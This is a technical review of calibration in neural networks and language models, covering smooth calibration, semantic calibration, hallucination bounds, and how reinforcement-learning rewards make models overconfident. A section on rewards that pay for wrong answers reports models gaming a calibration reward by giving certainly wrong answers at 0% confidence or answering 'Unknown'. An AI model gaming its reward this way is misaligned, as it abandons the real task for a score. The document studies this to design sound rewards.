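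No real network is perfectly calibrated, and a network can't easily make adjustments that jump abruptly. Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only gentle adjustments, which change a reported probability $f$ to $f+\eta(f)$, where the slope of $\eta$ never exceeds 1 in size. Let $G$ be the largest reduction in expected squared loss that such an adjustment can achieve, and let $s$ be the smooth calibration error. They prove that

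$$s^2 \le G \le 2s.$$

The proof is short. Adjusting by $\eta$ reduces the squared loss by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f)\,\eta(f)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(f)^2\bigr].$$

By the definition of smooth calibration error, the first expectation is at most $s$, so the reduction is at most $2s$. For the lower bound, we take the $\eta$ for which this expectation equals $s$ and adjust by $s\,\eta$ instead. Since $|\eta| \le 1$, the reduction is at least $2s^2-s^2=s^2$.

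The engineer's monitor from the first section reported 90% for every change when only 75% were harmless, so $s=0.15$. Replacing 90% with 75% lowers the expected squared loss by $s^2=0.0225$, from 0.21 to 0.1875.

Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for log loss, where the adjustments are gentle changes to the logits. If no such adjustment lowers the log loss by more than 0.0002, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. The model may still be far from the best possible predictor, because the condition compares it only with adjusted versions of itself.

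Minimising a proper loss doesn't always satisfy this condition, even with unlimited data. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a single input $x$, spread evenly between −3 and 1 for one class and between −1 and 3 for the other. The true probability is 50% everywhere between −1 and 1. A logistic curve can't stay flat over that range and then jump, so the best one gives about 80% for inputs just below 1. A simple adjustment would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't represent it.

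A deep network could represent such an adjustment with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a well-trained network therefore probably already includes any adjustment that would improve its loss. This step is informal, and it requires the training loss to track the test loss. The image classifiers of 2017 had no easy improvements left on their training images, but they still had some on test images.

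### From tokens to answers

A model can be calibrated on individual tokens without being calibrated on whole answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated at the token level, but they mostly produce gibberish. Even a good model's probability for the token "Paris" isn't its confidence that the answer is Paris, because the model might also begin that answer with "It's" or "The capital".

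*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* defines a model's confidence by the meaning of its answers. The researchers sample many answers to the same question and group those that mean the same thing. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as correct if that group matches the reference answer. A semantically calibrated model is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%.

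The paper proves a version of the proper-loss theorem for this measure. A model is semantically calibrated exactly when it can't lower its log loss by raising or lowering the probability of every answer in its largest group by an amount that depends only on its semantic confidence.

Making such a change one token at a time is difficult because, before it produces the first word, the model needs an internal estimate of where each opening is likely to lead. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to a question are Paris, but on questions like this the top answer is right only 60% of the time. Half the answers begin with "It's", and 90% of those end in Paris. The other half begin with "The", and 50% of those end in Paris. To reduce Paris to 60% by making all Paris answers less likely by the same factor, the model also has to begin with "It's" about 45% of the time instead of 50%.

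The theory therefore predicts semantic calibration when a base model can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the correct answer. The equivalence between calibration and the lack of easy improvements is a theorem, but the claim that pretraining finds these improvements has only partial theoretical support.

The prediction can fail in three situations:

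- The model reasons before it answers. On a hard maths problem it usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps.
- Developers have trained the model with something other than log loss, as they do in reinforcement learning.
- The questions differ from the training text. TruthfulQA, for example, is a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Measurements of base models

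Early measurements used multiple-choice questions, where a single token gives the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that base models' calibration on such questions could improve with size. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on such questions before and after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints both charts and notes that the pretrained model was well calibrated.

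Other early results were less favourable. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested Meta's first LLaMA models with zero to eight solved examples in the prompt. On a sentiment task, the 30-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.3 percentage points with one example and 8.0 with eight. On common-sense questions where the model wrote an explanation before answering, its ECE was 28.9 points with eight examples.

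*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports the largest test of semantic calibration, covering more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used two maths datasets and two factual ones, and sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale.

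Reasoning made base models miscalibrated on maths, as the theory predicted, but it made them underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer among a model's samples was almost always right, although a much smaller share of the samples gave it. For example, if 30 of 50 samples give the same answer and such answers are nearly always correct, the model's confidence is 60% and its accuracy is close to 100%.

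Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead found many confident mistakes after reasoning, but the two studies measured different things. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability of the answer token after a single written explanation. That explanation has often already determined the answer, so the probability can be close to 100% even if the explanation is wrong. Sampling many separate explanations shows how much their answers vary. An engineer who wants a probability from a model that reasons therefore has to decide whether that probability should include uncertainty about the reasoning.

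The researchers also tested the mechanism directly. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well. An engineer could run this check before collecting any labeled answers.

Sampling adds its own bias to confidence estimates. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that the most common answer's share of the samples overstates, on average, the model's true probability for its most likely answer. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one in a sample has an average share of about 56% with 50 samples and 62% with ten. Wang and colleagues correct this bias by choosing the answer from one set of samples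 and measuring its share in another.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) evaluated six base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They scored the probabilities of all four options, not just the top one, so the values aren't directly comparable with those for image classifiers. They also asked each model to state its confidence in each option as a percentage.

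| Base model | Accuracy | ECE of answer probabilities | ECE of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 63% | 6.6% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74% | 5.7% | 17% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 68% | 4.3% | 45% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81% | 4.0% | 40% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49% | 6.2% | 46% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73% | 10.3% | 52% |

The larger Llama model has about a ninth as many training tokens per parameter as the smaller one, but its ECE is slightly lower. Both ratios may be high enough that the difference no longer matters. For every model, the stated percentages are much worse calibrated than the answer probabilities. The proper-loss argument applies to the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, and it gives no reason to expect the stated percentages to match them.

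### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Suppose the engineer fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a monitor on 2,000 reviewed changes, each with a single label. The model has 4 million parameters per label, so it is heavily overparameterized for this task. The first pass through the data resembles pretraining because every case is new, but on later passes the model can memorise the labels. If the engineer keeps training until the model fits every label with near certainty, the model's ECE should approach its error rate, as it does for logistic regression on separable data.

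*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated training increased calibration error in open models trained to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Kalai and colleagues cite a related result from 2024, in which fine-tuning on new information reduced false statements at first and increased them later.

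A model can stay fairly well calibrated after fine-tuning with log loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that both the base model Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned with log loss to follow instructions were fairly well calibrated. The risk of miscalibration probably comes from repeating a small dataset many times. Early stopping based on log loss on held-out changes should reduce it.

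### Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

Suppose a base model has learned nothing about a person's birthday. The calibrated response is to give each date a probability of 1/365. If a user asks for the birthday, the model samples one date and states it, and the statement is almost certainly false. The model's probabilities were right, but its sentence doesn't show that the date had a probability of only 0.3%. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

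Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, and assume that the training documents contain no errors and at most one such fact each. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents. Their argument has three steps:

1. The monofact rate estimates how often new text will contain an unseen fact. If we remove one document at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data is exactly the monofact rate. The next new document should have about the same chance of containing an unseen fact.
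2. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text. If the monofact rate is 20%, that is about 20%.
3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods.

With probability at least 99%, the simplest version of the bound for $n$ training documents is

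$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

The last two terms are tiny when the corpus is large and the type of fact has many plausible false versions. Miscalibration here is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to groups of statements and those groups' share of real text.

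Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They turn the model into a classifier that labels a text valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of generating errors is then at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus a miscalibration term $\delta$. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling is easy to classify, but they make errors on birthdays that weren't in their training data, which are impossible to classify.

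The extension also explains why pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. One simple way to adjust the model is to multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale so that the total is 1. The slope of the log loss with respect to this factor has magnitude $\delta$, so if $\delta$ weren't zero, adjusting the factor would lower the loss. The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues relies on the same reasoning.

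This argument does not explain every falsehood. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a base model to make arithmetic errors, since arithmetic follows rules, or to invent article titles, since these usually appear many times in the training data. Such errors need another explanation, such as a model too limited to learn the rules of arithmetic.

In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) found that hallucination rose roughly in proportion to the monofact rate. They also deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

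### Objections to the argument

Kalai and Vempala hold that hallucination is avoidable, although their paper's title suggests otherwise. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". This system predicts ordinary text very poorly, so it violates the theorem's calibration condition. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model that serves its users well should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

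That conclusion can mislead because engineers need a different kind of calibration from the one in the theorem. A model meets the theorem's condition if it produces each kind of statement as often as it appears in real text. Engineers need the model's stated confidence to match its accuracy, so that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A model that declines to guess unseen birthdays fails the theorem's condition but can still meet the engineers', so reducing hallucination doesn't require giving up reliable probabilities.

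Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under similar assumptions, any model that gives positive probability to statements outside its training data will very likely hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. A larger corpus alone doesn't change this. Calibration matters only because it forces the model to give unseen statements some probability.

A more serious objection is to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry, where known compounds make some new formulas more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that the assumption would also make discovery practically impossible. They instead assume a set of candidates that each have a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is 20%, a model that proposes such candidates makes one discovery for every four falsehoods. In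 their experiments, models made more discoveries when more facts appeared only once in the training data. The original bound is therefore convincing for isolated details but much less so for subjects with learnable structure.

Das and Srivastava explain that the framework counts a statement as a fact only if it can occur in the source of the training text. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain would count as a hallucination.

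How many correct answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors depends on its discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as on its calibration. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce the errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones, because too many right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

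## Language models after post-training

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Log loss is lowest when the model reports the true probability, but this reward is highest when the model always gives its most likely answer. It therefore makes models overconfident even with unlimited data.

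### Why rewarding correct answers makes a model certain

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and among all the questions that look the same to the model, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A calibrated base model gives A with probability 0.6. If training changes this probability to $q$, the expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

The base model's average reward is 0.52 and that of a model that always answers A is 0.60, so training pushes $q$, the probability of answering A, to 1. With two possible answers, the expected reward is one minus the expected absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and the absolute difference isn't a proper loss.

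Developers can also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is a strength $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is

$$D(q) = q\ln\frac{q}{0.6} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.4}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, training maximises $0.4 + 0.2q - 0.1\,D(q)$. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + \frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.405 + 2 = 2.405,$$

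so $q \approx 0.92$. For any true probability $p$, the same steps add $(2p-1)/\beta$ to the logit:

| True probability of A | Probability after training, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 77% |
| 60% | 92% |
| 75% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 99.996% |

If the engineer trained the payment monitor this way, it would report a 99.8% probability that a change is harmless when the true probability is only 75%. The engineer would then stop checking such changes, although a 25% chance of harm justifies a check. The true probabilities could still be recovered in principle, because the penalty keeps different probabilities from producing the same report. Without the penalty, the monitor would report 100% for every probability above 50%, so its output would show only which answer is more likely.

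Training for reasoning often leaves the penalty out, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does in its experiments. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states a general version of the result, in which the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is slightly too strong, because dividing the probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. The result also concerns one question with a known answer, for which certainty is justified. Certainty is harmful on new questions, because a model that is certain about its training questions will usually be just as certain about similar ones with different answers. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, its average confidence on test problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

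Training on human preferences adds another bias. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which responses people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Leng and colleagues (2025, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) found that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. If the KL penalty has weight $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of only 0.1 for confident wording multiplies its odds by $e \approx 2.7$. A model that originally sounded confident half the time would then do so 73% of the time, or 95% with a bonus of 0.3.

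### Answer probabilities

An engineer can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities of its answer tokens, the share of repeated samples that agree, or a percentage the model writes. Post-training affects all three, but not equally.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared their six base models with the post-trained versions on MMLU. They ran each post-trained model with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant.

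| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 points and accuracy by 3.7 points. The chat template added only another 2.7 points of ECE, so the training itself caused most of the increase. The models went through several kinds of post-training, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. But the base model Mistral-7B had stayed fairly well calibrated after fine-tuning with log loss, which suggests that the objective matters more than the extra training.

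After training with a correctness reward, a language model's ECE can approach its error rate, the limit for logistic regression on separable data. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way. It got 43% of the maths problems wrong, and its answer probabilities had an ECE of 41 points. In a similar experiment by Damani and colleagues on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the error rate was 37% and the ECE was 36 points. As with base models, part of this overconfidence comes from measuring the probability after the model has finished reasoning.

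Overall calibration can still improve during such training, because accuracy rises too. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, accuracy on five maths tests rose from 49% to 60%, and the ECE of the answer probabilities fell from 31 to 25 points. A separate measure of overconfidence rose from 31 to 36 points. (It can't be simply the overconfident part of ECE, which could never exceed the total.)

### Agreement across samples

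In the two-answer example, about 60% of a base model's repeated samples would be A, which matches its accuracy. After post-training, nearly all of them would be A, so the level of agreement among samples would no longer show the model's uncertainty.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe this as a common result of training for a single best answer. They tested it on patient descriptions that fit several diagnoses. When they drew three separate answers from a model trained with a correctness reward, only 62% were distinct, or about 1.9 diagnoses out of three. They don't report the same figure for the base model, so the size of the drop is unknown.

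One remedy is to train the model to write three different answers in one response, with a percentage for each. For a patient with fever who was coughing up blood, one response gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The average number of correct diagnoses per set of answers rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but the first answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 42%. On programming tasks, the first answer's accuracy rose from 29% to 49%. The method suits questions with a few plausible answers, where a single percentage wouldn't show the alternatives.

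### Stated percentages respond too little to difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) prompted 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 to give their confidence as a number. Across all question sets, their average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. But on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for the models, all except the smallest were underconfident.

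Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability for each guess.

| Required accuracy | Average stated confidence | True probability |
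|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

On a straight line through these two points, reported confidence rises by only 0.56 percentage points for each percentage point of true probability, and the line crosses perfect calibration at about 66%. The models are overconfident below that level and underconfident above it. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect. A likely cause is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it stays too close to its average. Subtracting nine percentage points from every report would remove the average overconfidence but increase the error on easy questions.

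Reasoning models did much better than the other models on LifeEval. Their stated confidence correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94 compared with 0.48), and their average ECE was 3.7 points instead of 15.0. They also rounded less, giving multiples of 5% in 61% of their reports, compared with 91% for the others. But reasoning doesn't guarantee good calibration on harder tasks. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked models to fill gaps in equational proofs and found widespread miscalibration, mostly overconfidence.

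Researchers disagree about whether stated percentages are better calibrated than answer probabilities. Michael and colleagues found the stated percentages slightly better calibrated for the three models they could compare, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found them far worse. This may be because Michael and colleagues asked for the probabilities of all the options together and scaled them to sum to 100%, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option separately, so a model could give high probabilities to several contradictory answers.

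### Models are more confident in their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same wording appeared either in the assistant's earlier message or in the user's.

All six models were more confident on average when the answer appeared to be their own. The difference was 18 percentage points when the models stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". It was smallest, at 16 points, when the researchers asked whether the answer was correct and used the probability of the token "true" as the measure of confidence.

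The test covered all four options for each question, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong. A model that always stated 100% would therefore have an ECE of 75 points, and the post-trained models' stated percentages had ECEs between 41 and 71 points. The size of the bias may differ for answers that a model actually gives, because the test included many that the model would never have chosen.

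The engineer may be able to improve calibration without retraining by copying the monitor's verdict into a new user message and asking how likely it is to be correct. In the experiment, moving the answer to the user's message reduced the ECE of stated percentages by 18 points on average.

### A reward for honest percentages

Damani and colleagues change the reward instead. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer and then a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $Y = 1$ for a correct answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

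$$R = Y - (c - Y)^2.$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected squared error is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The expected reward is therefore

$$p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $c = p$, so reporting the true probability is best. This leaves $p^2$, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. In the two-answer example, answering A and stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while answering B and stating 40% earns 0.16.

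The model should still always answer A. It expresses its uncertainty only in the stated percentage, so RLCR shouldn't be expected to make its sampled answers disagree again. In the diagnosis test by Puri and colleagues, 50% of the answers from an RLCR model were distinct, a smaller share than with the plain correctness reward.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with relevant paragraphs removed, using either a correctness reward or RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, 63.0% with the correctness reward and 62.1% with RLCR, but the ECE of the stated confidence was 37 points with the correctness reward and 3 points with RLCR. Both models had billions of parameters and were trained on the same questions, so overparameterization alone can't explain the overconfidence of the model trained with the correctness reward.

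RLCR also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward matters more than the prompt. The RLCR model's ECE was 9 points without the analysis, whereas adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone reduced its ECE only to 34 points.

The improvement carries over only partly to other subjects. On six other datasets, the model trained with RLCR had an average ECE of 21 points, compared with 46 for the model trained with the correctness reward and 40 for the base model. When Damani and colleagues sampled several contradictory answers to the same question from an unfamiliar dataset, the confidences often added up to more than 100%.

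### Some rewards pay for wrong answers

Under a squared-error reward without the correctness term, a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in training.

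For each reward, the table's middle columns give the best expected reward for an honest attempt that is right 60% or 40% of the time. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% always gets a reward of 0, so it is the better strategy whenever the honest attempt's expected reward is negative. The last two columns give the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after training on a version of HotpotQA.

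| Reward | Right 60% of the time | Right 40% of the time | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness − squared error (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness − 2 × squared error | 0.12 | −0.08 | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness − log loss | −0.07 | −0.27 | 20% | 2% |
| Squared error only | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0% | 0% |

When the penalty is twice the squared error, a model gets more reward by giving up than by answering if its chance of being right is below 50%. With log loss, this threshold rises to about 65%, and accuracy also falls more. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

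Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid the problem. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward must be highest when $c = p$, and this maximum must never fall as $p$ rises. The slope of the maximum is $f(p) - g(p)$, so a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at any stated confidence. For RLCR, $f(c) - g(c) = 2c$, which is never negative.

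They connect this condition with Kalai and colleagues' proposal to give models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold $t$. The engineer skips a check when a change is more than 80% likely to be harmless, which corresponds to $t = 0.8$ and a penalty of 4. Averaging such rules over all thresholds always gives a reward that satisfies the condition. With a weight of $2(1-t)$ on each threshold, the average is exactly the RLCR reward.

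Rewards that satisfy the condition can still lead to different errors in practice, because some penalize overconfidence more than others. Tan and colleagues ranked eight such rewards by how heavily they penalize overconfidence, and the trained models mostly followed the predicted order. The model trained on correctness alone was the most overconfident.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

In theory, a model that maximises the RLCR reward gives the answer most likely to be correct and reports the true probability that it is correct. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration nevertheless conflict during training. If an overconfident model's correct responses are more confident than its wrong ones, making the correct responses more probable also raises its average confidence. Reducing its confidence makes the confident responses less probable, which lowers accuracy because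 these responses are more often correct.

The calculation treats the model's success rate as fixed, but accuracy training raises it. Suppose average confidence is 95% for correct responses and 85% for wrong ones, and the model succeeds 40% of the time. Its overall average confidence is 89%, which is 49 points too high. If training raises the success rate to 50%, average confidence rises to 90%, and the gap shrinks to 40 points. In general, moving probability from wrong responses to correct ones can't raise average confidence by more than it raises the success rate. So the argument doesn't show that greater accuracy harms calibration, but it explains how a calibration reward could interfere with learning to reason.

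To prevent this interference, Ma and colleagues propose Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). It updates the reasoning and answer tokens using correctness alone, and the confidence tokens using a separate calibration reward. That reward compares the stated confidence with a mixture of the response's own correctness and the share of correct responses among eight attempts at the same question.

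They trained Qwen3-8B with each method and averaged the results over five maths tests:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 57.4% | 37.2% |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 13.9% |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 12.8% |

The correctness-trained model reached 60.4% when it didn't have to state its confidence. RLCR's accuracy was 3.9 points lower than that, but only 0.9 points lower when both models had to state their confidence. The largest drop was on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, where accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, or by about two of its 30 problems. On one set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7% with RLCR, while DCPO reached 31.4%.

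Tan and colleagues point out a theoretical weakness in DCPO. Its calibration reward uses the absolute difference between the reported confidence and a target, so reporting the true probability doesn't always maximize the expected reward. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and can't tell which of its responses are correct. If the target gives equal weight to a response's correctness and the model's average accuracy, it is about 80% for correct responses and 30% for wrong ones, and the model does best by always reporting 80%. DCPO's good results suggest that this weakness matters less in practice than keeping the two updates separate. Without that separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 25.8 points.

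Other experiments also show that RLCR can reduce accuracy, by an amount that varies with the model. On maths, Lee and Lee found that accuracy was lower with RLCR than with the correctness reward, falling from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59.5% to 52.1% for a Llama model. On unfamiliar subjects, however, the same Llama model was more accurate with RLCR (42.1%) than with the correctness reward (40.5%).

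Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, recovered part of the loss on maths, reaching 56.5% and 56.7%. The model reports its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. RL-ARC penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and any difference between the two confidences when the answer is right. These penalties favour some underconfidence. If both had a weight of 1, the model would score best by reporting 48% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time. As with focal loss, this underconfidence can offset the overconfidence that remains on new data.

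For most of the rewards that Tan and colleagues consider sound, accuracy stayed within about two points of correctness-only training. But the reward that most favoured underconfidence reduced accuracy on the easier problems of a difficult maths dataset from 53% to 33%. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy under RLCR peaked around step 400 and then declined, while the squared error of the stated confidence kept falling. An engineer who uses RLCR should therefore track accuracy separately, not just the combined reward. The conflict between accuracy and calibration seems to come from the training process, since correct answers and calibrated confidence are compatible at the optimum.

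### Training rarely tries low percentages

RLCR can reward a model for stating 60% confidence only if the model sometimes states it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before RLCR training, three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Even when the answers were wrong, the stated values clustered at a few high numbers.

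The clustering slows learning because the update for each percentage is proportional to how often the model states it. Suppose an answer is right 60% of the time, and the model states its confidence as either 95% or 60%. If it states 60% in one response in 100, the update towards 60% is about 25 times smaller than if it stated each value half the time.

When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. It had learned roughly the right average confidence but not how to adjust it to difficulty. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* reports an extreme case in which a model gave only confidence values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on one dataset. This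 didn't happen with a larger model.

Wang, Luo and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the model on examples that state many different confidence percentages. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the correct responses get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average across all 50 is still 60%. The fine-tuning trains the model to state low confidence in its wrong answers without training it to imitate their reasoning. On 16 tests, it improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

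### Guess rates on AA-Omniscience

Few published tests measure the stated confidence of the newest commercial models, but some measure how often these models guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a set of factual questions that models can decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals.

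The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm that published these rates gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 22% of its answers were wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

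These rates measure willingness to guess, because they depend on how sure a model has to be before it answers. Suppose two models have identical, calibrated probabilities for 100 questions. Each model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 40. The table compares the results if one model answers every question and the other declines the 40 hard ones.

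| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 65 | 35 | 0 | 100% | 30 |
| Declines the hard questions | 57 | 3 | 40 | 7% | 54 |

Both models are equally well calibrated, although their hallucination rates differ by 93 points. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, even if any confidence percentages it stated were badly wrong. To measure calibration, Artificial Analysis would have to collect a probability for each answer.

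## Correcting probabilities on held-out data

An engineer who can't retrain a model can still correct its probabilities, using labelled cases that played no part in training. John Platt introduced the standard method in 1999, for support vector machines. Platt scaling is a second, tiny logistic regression whose only input is the trained model's logit:

1. Set aside some labelled cases and compute the trained model's logit $z$ for each.
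2. Find the two numbers $A$ and $B$ that minimise the average log loss of $\sigma(Az+B)$ on these cases.
3. Report $\sigma(Az+B)$ for every new case.

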